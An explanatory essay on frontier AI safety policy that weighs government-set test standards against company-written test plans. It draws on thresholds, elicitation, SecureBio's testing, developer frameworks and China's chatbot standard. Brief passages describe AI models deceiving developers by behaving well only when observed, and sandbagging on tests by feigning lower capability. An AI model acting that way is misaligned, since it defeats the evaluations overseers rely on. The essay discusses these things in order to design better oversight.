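# Prescriptive standards or company-written test plans for frontier AI safety

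## What is being decided, and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near that level. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) reserves the term "frontier AI models" for those that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers run dangerous-capability tests before release to check for these abilities, for instance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

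A government that wants frontier AI tested for safety can impose a prescriptive standard, which comes from outside the developer and specifies which tests or safeguards to use and what result counts as a pass. Or it can require each developer to write its own test plan, stating which tests it will run, when, and what results would make it add safeguards or stop. Much of the disagreement is about arrangements between these two.

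### What developers test for, and what a threshold does

A company's test plan is usually part of its published safety framework, which also covers safeguards and decision procedures. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers the frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress. Some companies also check whether a model can spread across servers without human help, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its developer by behaving well only when observed.

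The biology testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an idea of what the work involves. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that describes itself as an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests models or reviews safety claims and has no financial stake in the developer. It received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. It asked the model difficult questions about virology and laboratory work, and on one test the model answered about 61% correctly, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also set multi-step tasks, including getting past DNA suppliers' order screening, and had virologists question the model by hand.

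For part of this testing, OpenAI supplied versions with some or all of the biological safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to answer reveals little about its abilities, so testers have to draw them out fully through prompts, tools or further training. This is called elicitation, and a test with too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

A test score has no consequences until somebody decides what should follow from it. A threshold is the test result or level of ability at which a stated safeguard or a halt is required. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm, and from thresholds for the computing power used in training. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's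 comparison contain capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

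Crossing a threshold triggers safety work, but does not usually keep a model off the market. GPT-6.2 Astra is on general release although OpenAI rates it High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for an earlier model, Astra. It paused internal activities with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. A full stop is reserved for cases where safeguards are inadequate. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight.

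### One requirement in four wordings

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It could write that requirement at four levels of detail.

| Wording | Who chooses the test | Who judges the result | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model must be safe" | The developer, if it tests at all | A court or regulator, probably after the event | Releasing a model that the court or regulator finds unsafe |
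| "Publish a plan and follow it" | The developer | The developer | Having no plan, or departing from it |
| "Publish a plan that covers these points and satisfies a reviewer" | The developer, within the listed points | The developer first, then the reviewer | Omitting a point, going ahead without the reviewer's agreement, or departing from the plan |
| "Run protocol P and do not release above score S" | The author of the standard | Whoever runs the protocol; the number settles it | Skipping the protocol, or releasing above S |

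A rule that "the model must be safe" implicitly covers the risk of a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. But it lets the developer decide how to test, or whether to test at all, and it leaves the meaning of "safe" open to dispute. For most products, courts can settle that meaning case by case as injuries occur. With a biological weapon, the first case might be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent.

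Under "publish a plan and follow it", the developer supplies the missing content, including the meaning of "novice". Anthropic uses the term for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, uses it for someone with only introductory biology experience. Each developer would be answerable for its own version and would judge its own evidence. That judgment can be cautious. In 2025, OpenAI reported in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its High safeguards anyway. If OpenAI had decided against those safeguards on the same evidence, an outsider would have struggled to show a breach.

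The more precise this wording is, the more it binds a company. In its current safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It could therefore replace one biology test with another without breaking a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, also found commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the companies had kept them.

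A company can also change its plan. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to meet those recommendations unilaterally. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. These changes were not necessarily improper, but a law that requires companies to follow their plans has to specify which version counts and whether a company may revise its plan after seeing a model's results.

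The wording with listed points and a reviewer removes some of that discretion. If a public body draws up the list, the list becomes a public minimum that every company-written plan must meet. For the novice case, it might require developers to test with safeguards off and to set the threshold before seeing any scores. The developer would still choose the tests but would then have to persuade the reviewer, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats full safety cases as an aspiration because the company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

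Much then depends on the reviewer's powers. In the United States, the reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, or an independent evaluator. Anthropic already provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. A reviewer whom the company must satisfy, by contrast, has a veto. Anthropic thinks that in the long run it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

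SecureBio's results can be used to try out the rule "run protocol P and do not release above score S". Let P be the virology test, run on a version with safeguards off and excluding any question the model refuses, and let S be the expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61%, far above that limit, so it fails without any debate over what "meaningful help" means. People would instead have to debate the choice of P and S. On the DNA-screening task, the version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while every version with the full production safeguards refused all the requests. If S were 50%, a protocol that tested the model without safeguards would block the release, while one that tested the finished product would allow it.

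In the same task, an early version with only the outer filters disabled refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A standard consisting of the virology questions alone would not have revealed the weakness, though a standard could prescribe both tests.

### Detail, authorship and legal force

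The four wordings involve three separate questions: how detailed the requirement is, who writes it, and whether it is binding. The answers can combine in almost any way, so the wordings don't form a single scale from loose, voluntary rules that companies write to strict, compulsory ones that governments write.

Companies can write detailed rules for themselves. An early version of Anthropic's policy specified spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and using a sixfold safety margin in testing. These rules were fairly prescriptive, but nobody could enforce them in court. Anthropic replaced both with more general language in October 2024, on the grounds that particular methods may go out of date. Outsiders can also write rules that bind no one. SecureBio, for example, voluntarily checks its own assessments against the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent evaluation. By contrast,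 a general legal duty to make models safe would be set by a public authority and have full legal force, but would contain hardly any detail.

The law can also hold a company to rules it wrote itself. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework that addresses this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It includes relevant parts of the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, so some of what OpenAI had undertaken on its own is now in a document with a legal purpose.

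An industry association, a group of states, or several developers acting together could write the standard, as could a single company or government. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. As a basis, it suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Although the proposal comes from a developer, it would provide a more uniform measure than any developer's private plan.

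The arguments are easier to judge when the questions are kept separate. If tests go out of date quickly, that is a reason not to write them into statute, but it doesn't justify leaving company plans unenforceable. Distrusting companies to write the requirements is a reason to have someone else write them, but that author might still choose general terms.

### From company policies to the first laws

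METR introduced the idea of a company scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability with matching safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The British government encouraged other developers to publish their policies before its AI Safety Summit in November. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a practice of setting thresholds and safeguards in advance and being ready to pause. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Opinion was already divided on when standards should follow. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that AI was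 not ready for standards as prescriptive as those for farm animal welfare. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at frontier developers, called self-regulation an important first step but expected that governments would have to create and enforce standards.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. If no safeguards could keep risks below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and the companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".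 Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks. Governments also agreed to work on thresholds at the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared ones, with biological and chemical weapons among the examples. GovAI counts the company frameworks as a foundation for the first laws, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

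## The case for letting companies write their own test plans

In July 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, Holden Karnofsky argued in a podcast interview that companies might have to write their own test plans (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He supported standards, with tests for dangerous abilities and a regulatory or voluntary framework to stop developers from releasing a dangerous model or training a larger one. But he had been advising ARC Evals, which later became METR, and had come to think that such standards were very hard to design. He also disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic.

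### Why the tests were hard to specify

Whether a test finds a dangerous ability in a model depends partly on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw the ability out. ARC Evals tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself without help, for instance by earning money and renting server space. As far as the group could tell, it could not. But ARC Evals had not yet tried fine-tuning, a fairly cheap round of extra training on the tasks the model failed. A new tool might also have changed the result. If a law had required that test as it stood in 2023, GPT-4 would have passed on incomplete evidence.

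Drawing out a model's abilities also takes skill and familiarity with the model, and developers usually know their own models much better than outside auditors do. Developers have many versions and features that they can't easily share all at once. A willing developer can narrow this gap, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it gave SecureBio versions with safeguards switched off, but the auditor still depends on the developer for access.

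Karnofsky also saw no clear way to decide when a developer should test again. A draft standard might bar a developer from building a bigger model once the current one shows early signs of being able to copy itself, but he asked how much bigger that meant. Models also improve through more efficient algorithms, better tools, further training and the ability to take in longer texts, so a limit on size would miss much of the progress. OpenAI's 2026 suggestion of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on size, but it would not capture improvements from better tools.

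A model that can recognise a test could undermine it by pretending to be less capable, which Karnofsky called sandbagging. He thought testers could look for this, for example by testing gradually larger models and checking for a sudden change in the trend of their scores. Without a reliable check for sandbagging, a pass on a prescribed biology test could be falsely reassuring.

Karnofsky concluded that the field was "not ready for a really prescriptive standard" like those for farm animal welfare. It might have to start by asking companies which tests they would run, when, and how they would know that a model had become too dangerous to keep scaling. In the long term, he also hoped for legislation, which he thought would work better if it built on tests already catching dangerous systems, but he doubted that legislators would act soon or well.

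Most of these problems are as hard for a company as for a regulator. A company that doesn't know how much larger a model must be before it needs a new test can't put the answer in its own plan either. Only the auditor's lack of knowledge is a direct reason for the company to write the plan. The other problems are reasons to have a plan that its author can revise quickly, and a company can usually revise a plan faster than a legislature can.

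### Expertise, experiment and evidence

Anthropic (2024) gave several further reasons in a July letter to the California Assembly about SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new state agency would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the law to require each developer to publish a protocol but let the developer decide its contents.

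One reason was the developers' expertise. Anthropic objected that the state agencies lacked firsthand experience of developing frontier models, whereas developers could draw on specialised knowledge and adjust as results came in. This is a good argument for involving developers, but they don't hold all the relevant knowledge. For instance, SecureBio, rather than the developer, found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. A regulator could also hire people from the companies or commission outside specialists.

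Anthropic also argued that the field needed experimentation. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its first scaling policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first launched a product under the policy. A legislature would probably have foreseen even fewer. If several companies try different plans, they should find more of these flaws, and others can copy whatever works.

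Such experiments can show which plans are workable, what they cost and how often they raise false alarms. They show much less about which plan would prevent a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and a company with a poor plan may go years without one. Someone also has to compare the results, which is difficult if companies use different tests and report them differently.

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that large developers publish both their framework and a system card, which summarises a model's tests and their results. People disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic argued that these disclosures could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. A legal requirement would also stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

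### The danger of fixing a bad test in law

In its 2024 letter, Anthropic warned of "locking the industry in" to poor practices. Training a frontier model can take several months, and the company thought it impractical to describe every later test in full, reproducible detail before training began. A year later, it added that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The report doesn't use this finding to argue for company-written test plans, but it is a useful example. Suppose a law passed in 2024 had barred the release of any model that beat most experts on virology questions. It would have blocked o3 a year later, whether or not o3 could help a novice succeed in a laboratory. The authorities would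 then have had to abandon the limit or enforce it even though it might not reflect the danger.

A bad requirement also takes effort away from better ones. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this happening with his company's own policy. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, items that matter very little are likely to consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% is an impression rather than a measurement. But Anthropic had this problem even though it could change its list whenever it liked, and Amodei points out that legislation is much harder to change.

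This objection is strongest against tests written into a statute. A legislature can instead set the goal and let an agency update the tests. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, it asked for regulators to have the power to update rules.

Waiting, too, can entrench bad practices. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's early designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community. Researchers warned about security in the 1970s, but the vulnerabilities persisted as the network grew and became commercial. Company test plans could become similarly entrenched if later laws simply adopt them.

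### When a detailed rule repays its cost

An older argument from legal theory supports leaving some rules unwritten. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of legal command. Lawmakers settle the content of a "rule", such as a speed limit, before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a "standard", such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, afterwards. Despite its name, a prescriptive standard for AI testing is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

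Rules typically cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out the right content in advance, but they tend to cost less to use, because people don't have to guess what the law requires and courts don't have to decide it afresh each time. A detailed rule therefore makes most sense when many similar cases will arise. If it costs an extra *D* to draft and saves *s* each time someone applies it, it saves money overall after more than *D*/*s* uses.

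Frontier AI has few developers, which counts against detailed rules because the cost of drafting them is spread over few releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that twelve developers each release three models a year. A biology protocol costs an extra $20 million to draft and saves $500,000 per release. It would take 40 releases, or a little over a year, to pay for itself. If it went out of date after six months, it would have covered only 18 releases and saved $9 million.

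The protocol is easier to justify if it also helps prevent disasters. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires. Suppose the protocol cut the chance of a billion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand for each release. That would be worth another $1 million each time, so the same 18 releases would yield $27 million and the protocol would pay for itself. For a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

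This holds only if the protocol is a good test. If it passed dangerous models, and developers relied on it instead of investigating further, the high stakes would make it worse than no protocol. So for frontier AI safety, Kaplow's argument depends less on the number of developers than on whether anyone can write an accurate test in advance.

A company-written plan falls between Kaplow's two categories. The developer settles the content before it acts, so it knows what it has to do, which is better than waiting for a court to define "safe" after a catastrophe. But every developer must pay to draft its own plan, and nobody else has checked that the content is right. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. Lawmakers could settle a simple requirement in advance, such as testing with safeguards switched off. This would be cheap to draft and might remain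 useful for years.

### "Trust but verify"

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report on how California should govern AI. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify" but takes no position on any particular bill.

One argument for letting developers write their own test plans is that they have the most complete information about their models. Another is that outsiders lack a mature science on which to base an alternative, since current evaluation techniques are "nascent and ad hoc", as Bommasani and colleagues put it. Governments that act early may therefore impose useless measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure, access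 for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents.

The case for verification draws on industries that knew about a danger and misled the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the best-informed party may have strong reasons to misreport what it knows, and that independent assessment would have made misreporting harder in these industries. They don't claim that AI companies have the same motives.

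They therefore call transparency necessary but insufficient. They also found that the industry was not very transparent. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for openness about risk-reduction measures was 31%.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements. Disclosure gives outsiders something to check, but Bommasani and colleagues also want third parties to do the checking and want legal protection for independent researchers and whistleblowers. Their reasoning supports letting companies write their own test plans only if outsiders can find out whether the plans work.

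### Why a company might not write a weak plan

The obvious objection is that a company will write a plan it can easily satisfy. Anthropic accepted part of this objection when it said in its 2024 letter that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Supporters of company-written plans therefore rely on outside pressures to keep the plans strict.

If plans and results are public, researchers, journalists and customers are supposed to be able to tell careful companies from careless ones. This requires plans specific enough to compare, and many are not. Publicity can also discourage candour. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

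Rivalry might also help. Karnofsky compared it with campaigns for farm animal welfare, in which companies that held out looked increasingly callous once a few competitors had agreed to change. Anthropic hoped that transparency would lead companies into "positive-sum competitions". Karnofsky also thought good tests could create large commercial incentives, as drug regulation has. Pharmaceutical companies work hard to demonstrate safety because they can't sell a drug until they satisfy the regulator.

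But drug companies don't write their own conditions for approval. If nothing stops a company from selling an unsafe model, rivalry can just as easily reward speed. Karnofsky's biggest worry about standards was that they would slow cautious developers while others raced ahead. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite mainly by saying that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and its competitors did not. This is strong evidence against relying on rivalry because Anthropic published the first such policy and had argued most fully for this approach.

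Whistleblowers could reveal what a company wants to hide. In 2025 Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported such lies. Anthropic has also supported a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. These measures would help expose a company that breaks its plan, but they would do little about one that follows a weak plan, because its employees would have no violation to report.

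Liability for false statements has the same gap, and it may even encourage vagueness. Companies that fear prosecution have a reason to promise "appropriate" testing rather than a named test before every release, because the vaguer promise is harder to prove false.

Under a stronger form of liability in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its plan had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. A court would compare the plan with best practice, so a company couldn't escape liability by writing a weak plan and following it. In August 2024, after amendments to SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote that considering the published protocols in liability cases would create "real incentives" to take foreseeable risks seriously.

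This is the best of the replies, because it penalises a company for writing a bad plan as well as for breaking its plan. But California never tried it, because of the veto, and it would take effect only after a catastrophe, when the damage may be far more than the company can pay. The court would also have to establish that the plan's defect contributed to the catastrophe, and if every company had a weak plan, "best practice" might not be very demanding.

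### Amodei's change of position

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei defends the earlier preference for transparency but says that the time for it has passed. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might become capable of producing biological weapons or acting dangerously on its own, but less clear what form the risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. Detailed legislation might have imposed pointless work and missed the most serious dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, expecting the evidence from them to guide more precise rules later.

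He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says exposed serious cybersecurity risks and proved that AI had become a matter of national strategic importance. He thinks biological risks may soon follow. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly, and proposes mandatory third-party testing, with government power to block dangerous releases.

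Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But Anthropic also stood to benefit from the lighter rules it had favoured before, so we can't use its commercial interest to judge which position is right.

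The change fits the sequence Karnofsky suggested in 2023, with company plans first and regulation later. It seriously weakens the case for relying on company plans alone, because one of that case's main advocates no longer accepts it. However, Amodei offers more evidence that the dangers have become real than that the tests have become reliable. He proposes that a government agency or authorised private organisations evaluate models "according to certain standards", but does not say what those standards would contain. Whoever writes them would still have to decide how much elicitation is enough and when a changed model needs a new test.

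## The case for prescriptive standards

Supporters of prescriptive standards want a public body to decide in advance which test results should block a model, in enough detail that the developer can't dispute the decision afterwards. Part of this demand already has wide support among American campaigners. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking the US Senate to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The letter doesn't address how detailed those standards should be, and in a blueprint a month earlier ARI (2026) had proposed holding company-written frameworks to minimum federal standards, so the case for specifying the tests themselves needs further arguments.

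### What a common test makes possible

Nobody can properly compare two developers' claims that their models give novices no meaningful help, because companies such as Anthropic and G42 define "novice" differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal that circulated in November, lists the lack of a common measure as the first problem. It argues that without one, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain about liability. A shared test would help even those who want companies to experiment with different safeguards, since they need a way to compare the results.

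A prescriptive standard could also stop penalising developers for testing thoroughly. Suppose, using invented figures, that two models could each answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions if testers drew out their full ability, and that safeguards are required at 50%. One developer spends a month drawing out its model's ability and gets a score of 55%. The other spends two days and gets 35%. Under company-written plans, only the developer that tested more thoroughly has to add safeguards. A standard can specify the time, tools and extra training that go into the test, as well as the score that triggers safeguards.

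Prescriptive standards also make a breach easier to prove. Without a standard, a regulator who accuses a developer of inadequate testing has to persuade a court of what adequate testing would have been. If a standard names the protocol and the limit, the regulator can rerun the protocol and compare the result with the limit. Employees also have a clear violation to report if the developer skips a required test.

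Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to companies deciding whether their own systems are safe, and notes that drug companies have to run clinical trials under a Food and Drug Administration framework. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. These figures help explain why independent checks are scarce, but they also suggest that a government would struggle to write and run good tests. A company could also run a well-written government test badly, so a standard needs an outside examiner as well as an outside author to stop companies judging their own work.

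Careful developers can benefit from a rule that also binds their rivals. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. A company that does this alone gives its competitors six weeks, but no company falls behind by complying with a standard that delays them all equally. Amodei has now proposed mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists competitive pressure among the critical weaknesses of frameworks that companies write and enforce themselves. But although a country can make foreign developers pass its test before they sell there, it can't easily control what they train at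 home.

Finally, a company can't loosen an outside standard that becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on Anthropic to reverse the weakening of its pause commitments and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic can ignore this advice. Governments can also weaken rules or decline to make them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord President Trump signed with leading AI executives in September relies largely on voluntary measures, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". But a regulator usually has to change a rule in public and hear objections first, which makes it harder to relax a limit soon after a model fails it.

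### China's numerical standard

China already has a standard that specifies question counts and pass rates for tests, though it deals mainly with what chatbots say to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the earlier document already had sections on question banks.

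The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern political content, violence, false information and discrimination, and the rest include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving badly inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Testers need 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. They can distribute the remaining 870 as they like. They also use two smaller question banks to check whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers the ones it should.

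| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| The model refuses improper questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An imaginary chatbot passes three checks and fails a fourth. Human checkers find a listed risk in 93 of its 1,000 answers, so 90.7% are acceptable, above the required 90%. It refuses 287 of the 300 improper questions, where the minimum is 285, and 12 of the 300 legitimate ones, where the maximum is 15. But the software check flags 104 answers out of 1,000, leaving 89.6% acceptable, so the chatbot fails by four answers. The company may think this is harsh, but it can't claim that the meaning of "safe"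 is unclear.

The same arithmetic shows a serious weakness, which is that an average can hide a complete failure on one danger. Suppose another chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to every question about promoting terrorism but behaves perfectly otherwise. If that risk has the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000, and the chatbot will pass with a score of about 97.5%. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, so it will refuse about 96% and pass again. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but even one may be too many when the question is how to make a pathogen. A standard for frontier AI would therefore need a separate limit for each severe danger.

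The standard sets numerical requirements but leaves companies a good deal of control. It specifies the size and coverage of the question banks but not the questions, which a company assessing its own service can write itself. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside universities and state bodies. Its legal force is also limited. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the sampling methods and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". A commercial catalogue, which translates the title as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists the whole document as a recommended national standard. In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation text, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese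 companies release new models.

China's experience shows that officials and companies can agree on exact pass marks for AI models. It is much weaker evidence on whether such marks prevent harm, or whether anyone could set them for the frontier AI abilities that worry people most.

### Hazard levels borrowed from laboratories

The November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, addresses those abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

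Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during development whether each model's safeguards match its risk. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

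One of the proposal's models is the system of biosafety levels that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. The website *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource* summarises its four levels. Level 1 is for well-understood organisms that are not known to make healthy adults ill, and an open bench and standard precautions are enough. Level 2 is for moderate hazards and adds restricted access, warning signs and safety cabinets for some procedures. Containment becomes stricter up to level 4. Once a laboratory knows its level, it knows what it has to install, without having to estimate the probability of an outbreak or negotiate its own precautions.

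Company safety frameworks already have a similar structure. The proposal's main change is that public agencies would define the levels and outsiders would decide whether a company had met them. That would prevent a developer from redefining a level after its model had reached it.

The comparison with biology is weaker for deciding which level applies. Laboratory staff usually know in advance which organism they will handle, and specialists have already studied it. A new AI model's abilities are partly unknown until someone tests it, and they can grow when a user connects it to better tools. A hazard scale for AI therefore needs tests for assigning models to levels, and the proposal doesn't describe any. Its examiners could partly make up for this, since an expert inside the company may notice a danger that no official test covers. But the outcome would then depend on that examiner's judgment,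 which would remove some of the certainty that makes a prescriptive standard attractive.

### When nobody can agree on a test

Karnofsky's main objection in 2023 was that nobody yet knew how to specify good tests. Koen Holtman, who was then helping to write technical standards for the European Union's AI Act on the JTC 21 committee, replied that disagreement among experts was a smaller obstacle than Karnofsky thought.

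In Holtman's account, the committee that writes a safety standard decides how safe a product must be and what evidence would show that it is safe enough. If its experts can't agree on an evidence-based way to show this for a certain kind of product, the standard contains no method for it and the product can't comply. If the law requires compliance before sale, the company can't sell the product. For an AI system on the internet, that means the company can't let people in the EU interact with it. Holtman expected the most dangerous cases to be the easiest to decide, because experts would soon agree that they could not verify a wildly unpredictable system. He added that the AI Act gives companies some other legal routes to market when they can't meet a standard, but all of them involve some expert scrutiny.

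Under Holtman's rule, a missing test stops a release, whereas company-written plans normally let it go ahead. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to help invent a better test. Karnofsky himself had admired this feature of drug regulation.

However, the rule might block nearly every new model. In June, Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young", and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* sees little prospect of anyone truly certifying a model as safe. If a committee took the same view, no new frontier model could go on sale. Some people would welcome that, but few governments seem likely to accept it. Governments would probably press the committee to adopt whatever test was available, and members from industry would have good reason to agree. Models might then be approved for sale using a poor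 test.

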